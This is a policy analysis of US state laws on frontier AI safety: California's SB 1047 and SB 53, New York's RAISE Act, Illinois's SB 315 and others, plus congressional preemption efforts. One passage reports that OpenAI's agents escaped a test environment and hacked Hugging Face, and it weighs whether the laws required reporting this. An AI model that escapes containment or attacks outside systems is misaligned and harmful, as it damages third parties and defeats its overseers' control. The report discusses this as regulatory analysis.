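| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing cost, plus some fine-tuned models | Over 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Developers with full duties | All developers of covered models | Those with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety document | Protocol in place before training, published with redactions | Published framework, reviewed yearly |
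| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No restriction on release |
| Shutdown | Must be able to stop all copies it controls | No requirement |
| Outside checks | Annual independent audit from 2026 | No audit, but must disclose any role of outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, mostly for actual harm; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
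| Whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers working on critical risks | Employees working on critical risks |
| Main penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeats, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |
| Computing providers | Must identify customers able to train a covered model | No requirement |
| Updating the thresholds | State agency can change the computing limits | State department advises the legislature |

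SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 on almost every point of comparison, but its penalties are easier to trigger. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish a framework even if its models have harmed nobody.

### Why the second bill became law

According to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September 2025 with 59 votes in favour. That was 11 more than SB 1047 had received. Support in the Senate hardly changed. The final vote there was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), compared with 30 to 9 for SB 1047. Both bills had enough votes to pass, so the difference in outcome came from Newsom's decisions.

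Newsom probably signed SB 53 mainly because it was weaker than SB 1047. It dropped the parts of SB 1047 that could have stopped a release or made a developer pay damages. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the leading companies already published much of what SB 53 required. Newsom had also signed earlier disclosure laws without needing an expert panel first. He approved AB 587 in 2022, and in the same season that he vetoed SB 1047, he signed AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about the data used to train generative AI.

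However, weakening a bill is not always enough to get it signed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even after the August 2024 amendments removed a regulator and narrowed the penalties. SB 53 also did little to answer the main objection in his veto message, that SB 1047 overlooked dangerous models from small companies. It kept the same computing threshold and added a revenue threshold, so its full duties fell on even fewer developers. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, CCIA and TechNet, made this point in a joint letter that quoted the governor's own experts against the bill. If small companies' models had been Newsom's greatest concern, he would have had a strong reason to veto SB 53 too. Perhaps the burden on developers mattered more to him than his message suggested.

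Company positions changed less between the two bills than the outcome did. Anthropic gave qualified approval to SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53. In its letter of support, it contrasted the new disclosure rules with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates" and argued that a legal minimum would stop competition from pushing developers to cut back on safety. The committee's list of registered opponents did not include OpenAI, though *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as having opposed the law.

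The three business groups said they would oppose SB 53 unless it was amended further. They wanted at least 60 days to correct violations and more flexibility on the 15-day deadline, and they considered a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also argued that existing law protected whistleblowers. That is true of employees who report illegal acts, but the expert report had pointed out that a developer can act dangerously without breaking any law. Newsom signed the bill despite the groups' opposition, which shows that he did not need the industry to agree. Anthropic's support may have made signing easier, but it is hard to count as a separate cause because the company gave it largely in response to changes in the text.

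Newsom's role is the hardest explanation to assess. He commissioned the report, Wiener built the bill around it, and a second veto would have looked like a rejection of advice he had asked for. He also had a reason to want credit for SB 53, which he called a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But there is little public evidence that he or his staff drafted particular provisions. The final text also departed from the report on outside evaluation and company size, so expert advice cannot fully explain what he signed.

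The report probably made it easier for Newsom to sign a law on frontier AI, while SB 53's lighter duties made that bill acceptable to him. Comparing the two bills cannot show how much each factor contributed, because both factors changed at once. Federal policy had also changed. In 2024 Newsom had cited the work of the U.S. AI Safety Institute as a source of evidence for future rules. By the time SB 53 reached him, President Trump had rescinded the Biden administration's main order on AI safety, which weakened the case for waiting for federal action.

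### The law in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and outsiders can only partly judge how well companies are complying. Frameworks and model reports are public, but incident reports, whistleblower complaints and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law. The first anonymised summaries of incidents and complaints are not due until 2027. There are no publicly known fines under the law.

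A real incident soon tested the reporting rules. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho reported that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, which even a serious hack may not do. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting on its own without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI might have disputed that the hack increased that risk, but the argument for reporting it would have been much stronger. Wiener said that Newsom should have gone with the original draft.

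In August 2026 OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company's own systems had caused an incident, and it may have been trying to repair its reputation or to influence what comes next. The request still makes it harder for others in the industry to argue that the current duties are already too heavy.

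The whistleblower rules have a similar gap. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who is protected. SB 53 does not cover contractors, so it would not protect an outside tester hired to look for dangerous behaviour, who may be the first person to find it. An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on general employment law.

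In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) called the law a "critical first step". They wrote that California still needed to strengthen outside assessment and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also found that officials still had to work out how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by importance. The contributors know the subject well, but not all are disinterested, because some have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the reports. SB 53 gives no agency the power to widen its definition of an incident, so bringing a case like the Hugging Face hack within the reporting rules would probably take another act of the legislature.

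## New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, which was closer to the bill he had vetoed. It would have barred large AI developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislative leaders agreed to replace its text with wording based largely on SB 53. She signed the replacement in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

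### The bill that passed in June

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act, and BillTrack50 lists cosponsors from both parties. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also covered smaller models those companies made by distillation, in which a large model's output helps train a smaller one with similar abilities.

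The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. Before deploying a model, a developer had to put safeguards in place and, as under SB 1047, publish a redacted safety protocol and keep detailed test records. If the model still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not deploy it. "Deploy" included the company's own use of the model, except for training and evaluation.

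The bill was less strict than SB 1047, since it required no annual audits or shutdown capability and did not let the attorney general sue for damages. But it only partly fits the definition of a modest bill because of its deployment ban.

The ban also drew the most pointed criticism. The libertarian Reason Foundation argued in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to determine which risks were unreasonable. The bill did leave "unreasonable" undefined, and a company would have had to guess what it meant before each release. But the attorney general could only sue, and a judge would decide the case. The ban also applied only to the narrow list of critical harms.

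### How the governor rewrote it

A New York governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill after the legislature delivers it. The legislature did not deliver the RAISE Act until December, almost six months after passing it. By then the regular session was over, and if Hochul vetoed the bill, its sponsors would have had to pass it through both chambers again in 2026 unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override. The sponsors therefore had more to lose than Hochul if the talks failed. A veto was also a realistic threat. City & State (2025), a magazine on New York politics, counted 713 bills signed and 140 vetoed that year, which means Hochul vetoed about one in six.

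The delay also helped Hochul because California had enacted SB 53 in the meantime. She opened the talks with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act if the legislature refused, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The talks seemed to stall, with the governor treating her proposal as a final offer, before legislative leaders won some additions.

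In her signing message, Hochul wrote that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" and that she had agreed "certain clarifications" with the legislature, though these replaced the bill's entire text. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, attribute her position partly to technology companies, which had pressed their views "aggressively". The sponsors said that opponents had spent millions of dollars trying to kill or weaken the bill.

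There is little public evidence of which company asked for which change, but some of the changes came from California. Hochul started from SB 53, which already contained late concessions that California legislators had made to opponents, such as the $500 million revenue threshold.

On 19 December 2025 Hochul signed the June bill exactly as the legislature had passed it. The agreed changes came in a separate chapter amendment, S 8828, which she signed on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The June bill was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it, so on paper the stricter version seems to have been in force for eight days.

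This procedure also distorts passage rates. A count of enacted bills would include the RAISE Act and its chapter amendment as two successes, although the amendment repealed nearly everything in the original act.

### What the chapter amendment changed

The two texts compare as follows.

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 (S 6953-B) | Final version, signed in March 2026 (S 8828) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing cost, plus distilled models costing over $5 million | Over 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning |
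| Developers with full duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| Smaller frontier developers | No duties | Must publish basic facts about new models and report incidents |
| Harm addressed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
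| Dangerous models | No deployment if the risk is unreasonable | No restriction on deployment |
| Internal use | Treated as deployment | Regular risk summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Reportable incidents | Critical harm, and events that demonstrably raise its risk | Mostly events that cause actual harm |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
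| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division receive reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start date | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 |

The loss of the deployment ban matters most. Under New York State Senate bill S 8828, a large developer must explain how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and it must follow its own published framework. If that framework allows the release of a model with serious known dangers, the law does not prevent it. The June bill would also have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction to stop a release. The final law's section on violations mentions only fines, although it preserves remedies available under other laws.

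The change in coverage favours companies that spend heavily but earn little. City & State pointed out that many AI developers raise large sums from investors before they have much revenue, and that Chinese developers also tend to earn less. Under the final law, such a company must still report incidents, but the $1 million and $3 million penalties apply only to large frontier developers. California's expert group had advised against this kind of threshold.

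City & State called the 72-hour reporting deadline a "significant reversal" because Hochul had proposed California's 15 days. Under the final law, the 72 hours begin when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, even if it has not yet confirmed this. Both provisions improve on California's SB 53, but they apply to the same four kinds of incident.

A hack like the one OpenAI's agents carried out against Hugging Face would therefore probably not be reportable in New York either. The June bill defined incidents much as SB 1047 had, so it might well have covered such a hack. A broader definition would probably have helped the public more than a faster deadline.

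### The new office

The chapter amendment diluted the June bill in part, but it also created an office that the bill had lacked. The office sits within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in New York. Large frontier developers must pay for its work through fees. They must also file a statement every two years that identifies their contacts and, if they are privately held, anyone with a stake of 5 percent or more.

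A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The requirement resembles licensing, except that the law does not tell the office to judge whether a model is safe before accepting the statement. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed, a small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue.

The office's power to make rules could prove more important. The office may consider requiring more reports or publications if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. In principle, without another vote in the legislature, it could ask developers about near misses that fall outside the definition of an incident, an option California lacks. A developer might argue that a regulator cannot use a general power to get around a definition the legislature chose, and a court might agree.

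### Whether the law was gutted

Critics who say Hochul gutted the bill compare the final law with the June text. She removed the ban, cut the maximum fines by 90 percent and made the full duties depend on revenue. Berman and Oberfield concluded that the law "does not advance substantively further" than SB 53. The critics are right that little remains of the state's power under the original bill to stop a dangerous release.

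The sponsors compared the result with SB 53 instead. Bores, whose run for Congress was opposed by an industry-funded super PAC, said they had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". Gounardes called the New York law the strongest in the country. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) lists what they saw as its advantages over California's, including the new office, the shorter deadline and the $3 million fine for repeat violations.

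The final text supports most of that list, but some of the gains are small. For example, developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, while Hochul's proposal asked how they "approach" them. The sponsors also cited wider access to incident reports. The office can share these with other agencies, but the reports remain exempt from the state's public records law. New York is weaker than California on whistleblowers because neither the version before the deal with Hochul nor the final one protects them.

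Supporters of aligning the law with California's argue that doing so made it more likely to last. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed it as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called the law "a real step towards forging a national standard". These statements suggest that major companies can tolerate the law, which probably makes them less likely to sue. A company would also gain little from overturning duties in New York that it must still meet in California.

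There is also a principled argument for the lighter version. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That supports disclosure over technical mandates, but the June bill would also have let companies choose how to make their models safe, while holding them answerable for the result.

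The comparison with a veto is harder, because nobody can know whether Hochul would have carried out her threat. If she would have, the sponsors turned a likely defeat into a law with a permanent office, but if she was bluffing, they gave up the ban for nothing. California's experience suggests the threat was serious, since Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar ban a year earlier without obvious political harm.

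### Preparing for January 2027

The final law's duties, including the frameworks, model reports, incident reports and summaries of internal risks, begin on 1 January 2027. The office, now called DIGIT, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Large developers must register by the day the law takes effect. DIGIT's first public report on incidents is due in 2028.

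In September Hochul announced the first full-time employee of the state's AI oversight office, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had headed compliance at an AI security company. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, also reports that she raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch", which the June bill did not require. In November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit that will lead enforcement of the Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

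### Legal and federal threats

Berman and Oberfield predicted that challenges to the law would come "early and often". Almost a year later, there is no publicly known lawsuit against it. Companies may be waiting until the law applies to them, so the lack of known lawsuits is only weak evidence that they accept it.

The Trump administration is a more likely opponent. Eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the president ordered federal agencies to act against state AI laws they considered too burdensome. The Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge such laws in court. The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March, but it had still not done so by June, according to Washington Legal Foundation (2026). States with laws on the list could lose federal broadband money.

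New York is part of this dispute despite its alignment with California. Trump's order named only Colorado's AI law, but Republican Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy asked the Commerce Department to list the RAISE Act too, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence.

The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the Colorado law. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law. The case is a poor guide to the RAISE Act's prospects because the department argued that Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and the RAISE Act has no comparable rules. A challenge in New York would more likely claim that the state was regulating interstate commerce or, as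 X argued against AB 587, compelling companies to speak.

Congress could weaken the RAISE Act more than a lawsuit could. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that a bipartisan House draft released in June 2026 would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The draft would have put federal duties on large developers instead. Because the RAISE Act regulates developers, a provision like that could suspend most of it. Copying California's SB 53 would not protect the act, since the same provision would cover SB 53.

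## Illinois's SB 315 and other state frontier AI bills of 2026

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, making Illinois the third state with general safety duties for frontier AI developers. Most of the law follows California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, but it also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 53 at a late stage. An early version of the RAISE Act also required audits, but industry opposition led to their removal, according to *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, an edition of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Illinois kept the audit requirement, and only five legislators voted against the bill.

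### From placeholder to law in eight weeks

SB 315 began as a shell bill, a placeholder that legislators file early and fill with real content later. It cleared a Senate committee in March 2025 and then sat unused for more than a year. On 11 May 2026 its sponsor, the Democratic senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed the first of four amendments that turned it into an AI safety bill.

The Senate adopted all four on 21 May and passed the bill the same day by 52 votes to 5. The House passed it unchanged on 27 May by 110 to 0. The closest vote recorded in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) came two days earlier, when the House voted 66 to 29 to suspend one of its rules so that the bill could move faster. No House member later voted against the bill, so the 29 were presumably objecting to the haste.

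Using SB 315 as a shell let sponsors get around the legislature's deadlines. Two other frontier safety bills, SB 3261 and SB 3312, had been in the Senate since February. SB 3312 had a committee deadline of 24 April, and FastDemocracy's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026) shows no votes on the bill. SB 315 had already cleared its committee, so it could go to the floor once the Senate revived it. It includes the audits proposed in SB 3261, and it has the same title as SB 3312 and designates the same state agency to receive reports. The law firm Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists both earlier bills as failed, although much of their content is now law.

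The later amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that supported the bill. According to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, the amendments clarified who could act as an auditor, what an audit should cover and how to protect confidential information. They also delayed some duties by a year and confirmed that private citizens could not sue. These concessions were modest compared with the late changes that had weakened SB 53.

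### What the auditor checks

The law takes effect in two stages. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must file an annual statement of their contacts and main owners, and pay fees to cover the cost of administering the law. They must also publish reports on new models and send the state regular summaries of the risks of using their models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These duties add little for a company that already complies with the California and New York laws. Illinois also kept California's narrow definition of a reportable incident.

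The duty to publish and follow a safety framework starts on 1 January 2028, and so does the audit. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days before the audit duty applies to it. The version that the Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets out how the audit works:

- The auditor must have experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.
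- The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may insist that the auditor read documents on its premises and take no copies.
- The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to the state.

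A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation.

The trade groups NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315, arguing that an audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards. TechNet told a Senate committee that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting companies could already do the audits.

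*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, defends the law by pointing out that auditors mainly have to check whether the company did what its own framework said it would do. If a framework promises a particular test before release, an auditor can look for the results without deciding whether it was the right test. The objection would be stronger if auditors had to judge whether a model was safe.

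But this approach gives companies a reason to promise less. A specific promise is easier to check, and breaking it can bring a fine, so a cautious legal department might prefer vague wording. The NYU centre complains that some existing frameworks say only that a company "may" consult outside experts, and no auditor could find a company in breach of that. The law requires each framework to cover ten subjects but sets no minimum standard for any of them. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. The rules on fees and financial interests prevent the most obvious conflicts, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again still has some reason to be lenient.

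Illinois also tried to prevent a weaker federal standard from replacing its audit requirement. A developer can comply with the state law by following an equivalent federal standard, but only if that standard requires comparable audits. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the corresponding clauses in California and New York cover only incident reporting. The firm also thinks the audit requirement may leave Illinois more exposed to a federal challenge than the other two states.

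### OpenAI's change of position

In April 2026 OpenAI was backing a very different Illinois bill, SB 3444. It would have protected a frontier developer from liability if its model caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

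In mid-May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in writing that it did not support the liability protection in SB 3444. It said it had liked the bill's contribution to a coordinated approach and had said nothing about liability, and that some people had mistaken this for an endorsement. This explanation is hard to accept, because the liability shield was the central provision of SB 3444 and the bill's sponsor had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". The sponsor, whom PPC Land (2026) identifies as the Democratic senator Bill Cunningham, later became a chief co-sponsor of SB 315.

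OpenAI endorsed SB 315 the same week, apparently the first time it had backed a state bill requiring outside audits. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, explained the strategy in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. With Congress deadlocked, the company wanted several large states to pass matching laws that would together act as a national standard, an approach Lehane called "reverse federalism". He thought these Democratic states would regulate AI anyway, so the only question was "what kind" of rules they would choose.

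This explains why OpenAI wanted Illinois to copy California's law, but not why it accepted audits, which California's law lacked. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a frequent critic of the company, told Politico he would have expected OpenAI to lobby for the same law without the audits. The anger over SB 3444 may have made OpenAI want to be seen supporting something stronger, and Lehane said that safety rules could help reverse growing public opposition to AI. The audit was also a fairly small concession, since it was more than a year away and auditors would check the company against promises it had written itself.

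Not all of the industry followed OpenAI in supporting SB 315. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed it. An arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC network funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, expressed support only after the legislature had passed the bill, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. It is unclear how much OpenAI's switch affected the result. The margins suggest that the bill would have passed anyway, but legislators facing a more united industry might have been more willing to drop the audit.

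### Connecticut and Massachusetts

Connecticut passed its law by narrowing a much broader bill. Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, had tried in two earlier sessions to regulate the companies that develop and use AI for important decisions, such as hiring. Both times the Senate passed the bill and the House did not take it up. Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, had threatened to veto the 2024 version. In 2026 Lamont signed a compromise, SB 5, that covers chatbots, AI in employment decisions and a programme for testing AI products under relaxed rules. Duball and White (2026), in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*, describe the compromise as the result of three years of debate.

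Only a small part of Connecticut's SB 5 concerns frontier models. That part uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel. The protection began on 1 October 2026, and the channels must be ready by 1 January 2027. Most accounts do not count Connecticut and call Illinois the third state with a frontier safety law, presumably because whistleblower rules alone do not require a company to publish or follow a safety plan.

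Massachusetts considered a stronger law than Illinois's. One of its bills, S 2630, reproduces California's text, but the proposal that advanced went further. It would require an annual audit, a new catastrophic risk report every 180 days and an outside evaluation of the developer's models within 30 days of each report. The Illinois audit does not have to examine the models themselves.

The Senate added these rules to a $575 million economic development bill on 24 July 2026, according to Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The House had passed its own economic development bill by 148 to 2 earlier that month, according to Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, July 6-10* (2026). Steptoe's tracker therefore lists the package as passed by both chambers, but the House voted before the Senate added the AI rules, so its vote is not evidence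 that it supports them.

The proposal also showed the limits of OpenAI's support for state laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), the company praised the Illinois audit but warned against "policy creep" and said that states should not carry out highly technical reviews. A month later, it warned that the Massachusetts rules would cause confusion (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). The package was still pending on 20 August. It remained eligible for a vote because new rules let Massachusetts legislators vote on negotiated bills after the old deadline of 31 July (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*).

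### Counting the outcomes

Only a handful of state AI bills each session deal with catastrophic risk, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in the 2026 sessions, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by the startup advocacy group Engine.

*Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) found frontier AI bills in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. With California, New York and Connecticut, at least nine states considered one in 2025 or 2026. There may be others, since surveys tend to miss bills that attract little attention.

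| State | Main bill | Party in control | Relation to California's text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | Democratic | Original | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Democratic | Rewritten to match | Enacted December 2025, replaced March 2026 |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | Democratic | Whistleblower rules only | Enacted 2026 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Democratic | Copied, with audits added | Enacted July 2026 |
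| Massachusetts | Part of S 3228 | Democratic | Similar, with audits and model evaluations added | Pending: in talks between the chambers in August 2026 |
| Michigan | HB 4668 | Divided | Closer to the original RAISE Act, with audits | Pending: not enacted by July 2026, session ends in December |
| Nebraska | LB 1083 | Republican | Similar, with child protection plans added | Dead: stage unclear |
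| Tennessee | HB 1898 | Republican | Similar, with child protection plans added | Dead: stage unclear |
| Utah | HB 286 | Republican | Similar, with child protection plans added | Dead: stage unclear |

Four states have enacted a bill, three bills appear to have failed (in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah), and two were pending when last reported. The failures are inferred from timing. When Illinois passed SB 315 in late May, MultiState counted only California and New York as having already enacted such laws. By then the regular sessions in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah had ended, so their bills could no longer pass. Parts of those bills may have survived in other laws on chatbots or children.

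The success rate depends heavily on what counts as a case. Connecticut's law could reasonably be left out because its frontier provisions are narrow. Counting bills instead of states lowers the rate, because Illinois alone had four other bills that failed: SB 3261, SB 3312, SB 3444, and HB 3506, an earlier bill that also required annual audits.

| Method | Enacted | Dead | Pending | Enacted, as a share of decided cases |
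|---|---|---|---|---|
| One result per state | 4 | 3 | 2 | 57% |
| Leaving out Connecticut | 3 | 3 | 2 | 50% |
| Adding the four failed Illinois bills | 4 | 7 | 2 | 36% |
| Making both changes | 3 | 7 | 2 | 30% |

The lower figures are partly misleading because SB 3261 and SB 3312 count as failures, even though SB 315 carried out much of what they proposed. SB 3444 is also a doubtful case, because many safety advocates were glad it failed, even though it was called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act and required developers to publish safety documents.

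Several other bills are borderline cases. Virginia enacted HB 797, which only orders a study of independent organisations that could assess AI systems. Connecticut's legislature passed HB 5222, a voluntary pilot programme for such organisations. In California, SB 813 would require independent risk assessments and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. As of 9 September 2026, both were awaiting Governor Newsom's decision, according to Forkast (2026). Including them would raise either the enacted or the dead total, depending on his decision.

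### What separates the enacted bills from the dead ones

Party control fits the results best. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in all four states that enacted a bill, and Republicans controlled all three states where the bills died. If the four successes had been distributed at random among the seven states, the chance of this split would have been 1 in 35. That figure overstates the evidence because the cases are not independent. New York and Illinois copied California, and OpenAI concentrated on large Democratic states.

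Despite this pattern, Republican legislators sometimes support these bills. Every House Republican in Illinois who voted on SB 315 supported it, and the party's leaders in both chambers signed on as sponsors. Republican states are also willing to regulate AI in other ways. In the same session that HB 1898 died, Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly train an AI system to provide emotional support, according to Engine.

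Pressure from Washington may explain part of the difference. President Trump's December 2025 order against burdensome state AI laws applied to every state, but Republican legislators had more reason to avoid a fight with a president of their own party. The White House reportedly opposed Utah's HB 286. If it did, the bill, which might otherwise have passed, faced opposition that Pritzker and the Illinois Democrats could ignore.

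Democratic control doesn't guarantee that a bill becomes law either. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, Connecticut's broader bill failed twice, and four frontier AI bills failed in Illinois. In those states, the governor's position and the choice of bill text seem to matter more than party control.

Session length explains only some of the difference between states. Utah's legislature meets for 45 days a year, and Nebraska's had 60 working days in 2026, so a contested bill had little time in either state. But Connecticut's 2026 session lasted only about three months, and Illinois passed SB 315 sixteen days after the first substantive amendment. Massachusetts and Michigan, whose legislatures meet for most of the year, had not finished their bills by the summer. A short session probably hurts a bill mainly when legislative leaders are unsure about it, because they can find time for a bill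 they want.

The failed bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah also built on California's text, so copying it does not explain why some bills passed and others did not. All three added a duty to publish plans for protecting children, which brought them closer to the disputes over chatbots and online safety. This may have cost them support, but the sponsors may equally have added it to win over Republican colleagues who cared more about children than about catastrophic risk. Extra duties do not by themselves prevent a bill from passing, since Illinois added the audit requirement that technology trade groups most disliked and still passed its bill almost unanimously.

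## Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws

Congress can override all state AI laws with a single statute, which would spare companies that dislike those laws from fighting them one legislature at a time. Republican leaders and the White House have tried to get such a statute passed three times since May 2025, and each attempt has failed. Much of the industry wanted preemption, although Anthropic opposed the 2025 version. The failures suggest that industry opposition isn't the main reason modest technology bills die in Congress. If it were, a measure freeing companies from regulation should have done much better, especially with Republicans controlling both chambers and the presidency.

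### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law that specifically regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, without putting federal rules in their place. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the clause and would otherwise have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

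Republicans put the ban on state AI laws in a budget reconciliation bill to avoid a Senate filibuster. Reconciliation rules did not allow a plain ban, so Ted Cruz made it a condition of federal broadband grants. A state could keep enforcing its AI laws if it gave up the grants.

Marsha Blackburn, KOSA's lead Republican sponsor, was among the Republicans who still objected. Her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and a company could have argued that almost any serious child safety rule did.

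Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*. She argued that Congress should not stop states from protecting people until it had passed protections of its own, such as KOSA. She then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. Senators can propose any number of amendments to a budget bill just before the final vote, and a simple majority decides each one. On 1 July 2025 the Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment 99 to 1, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

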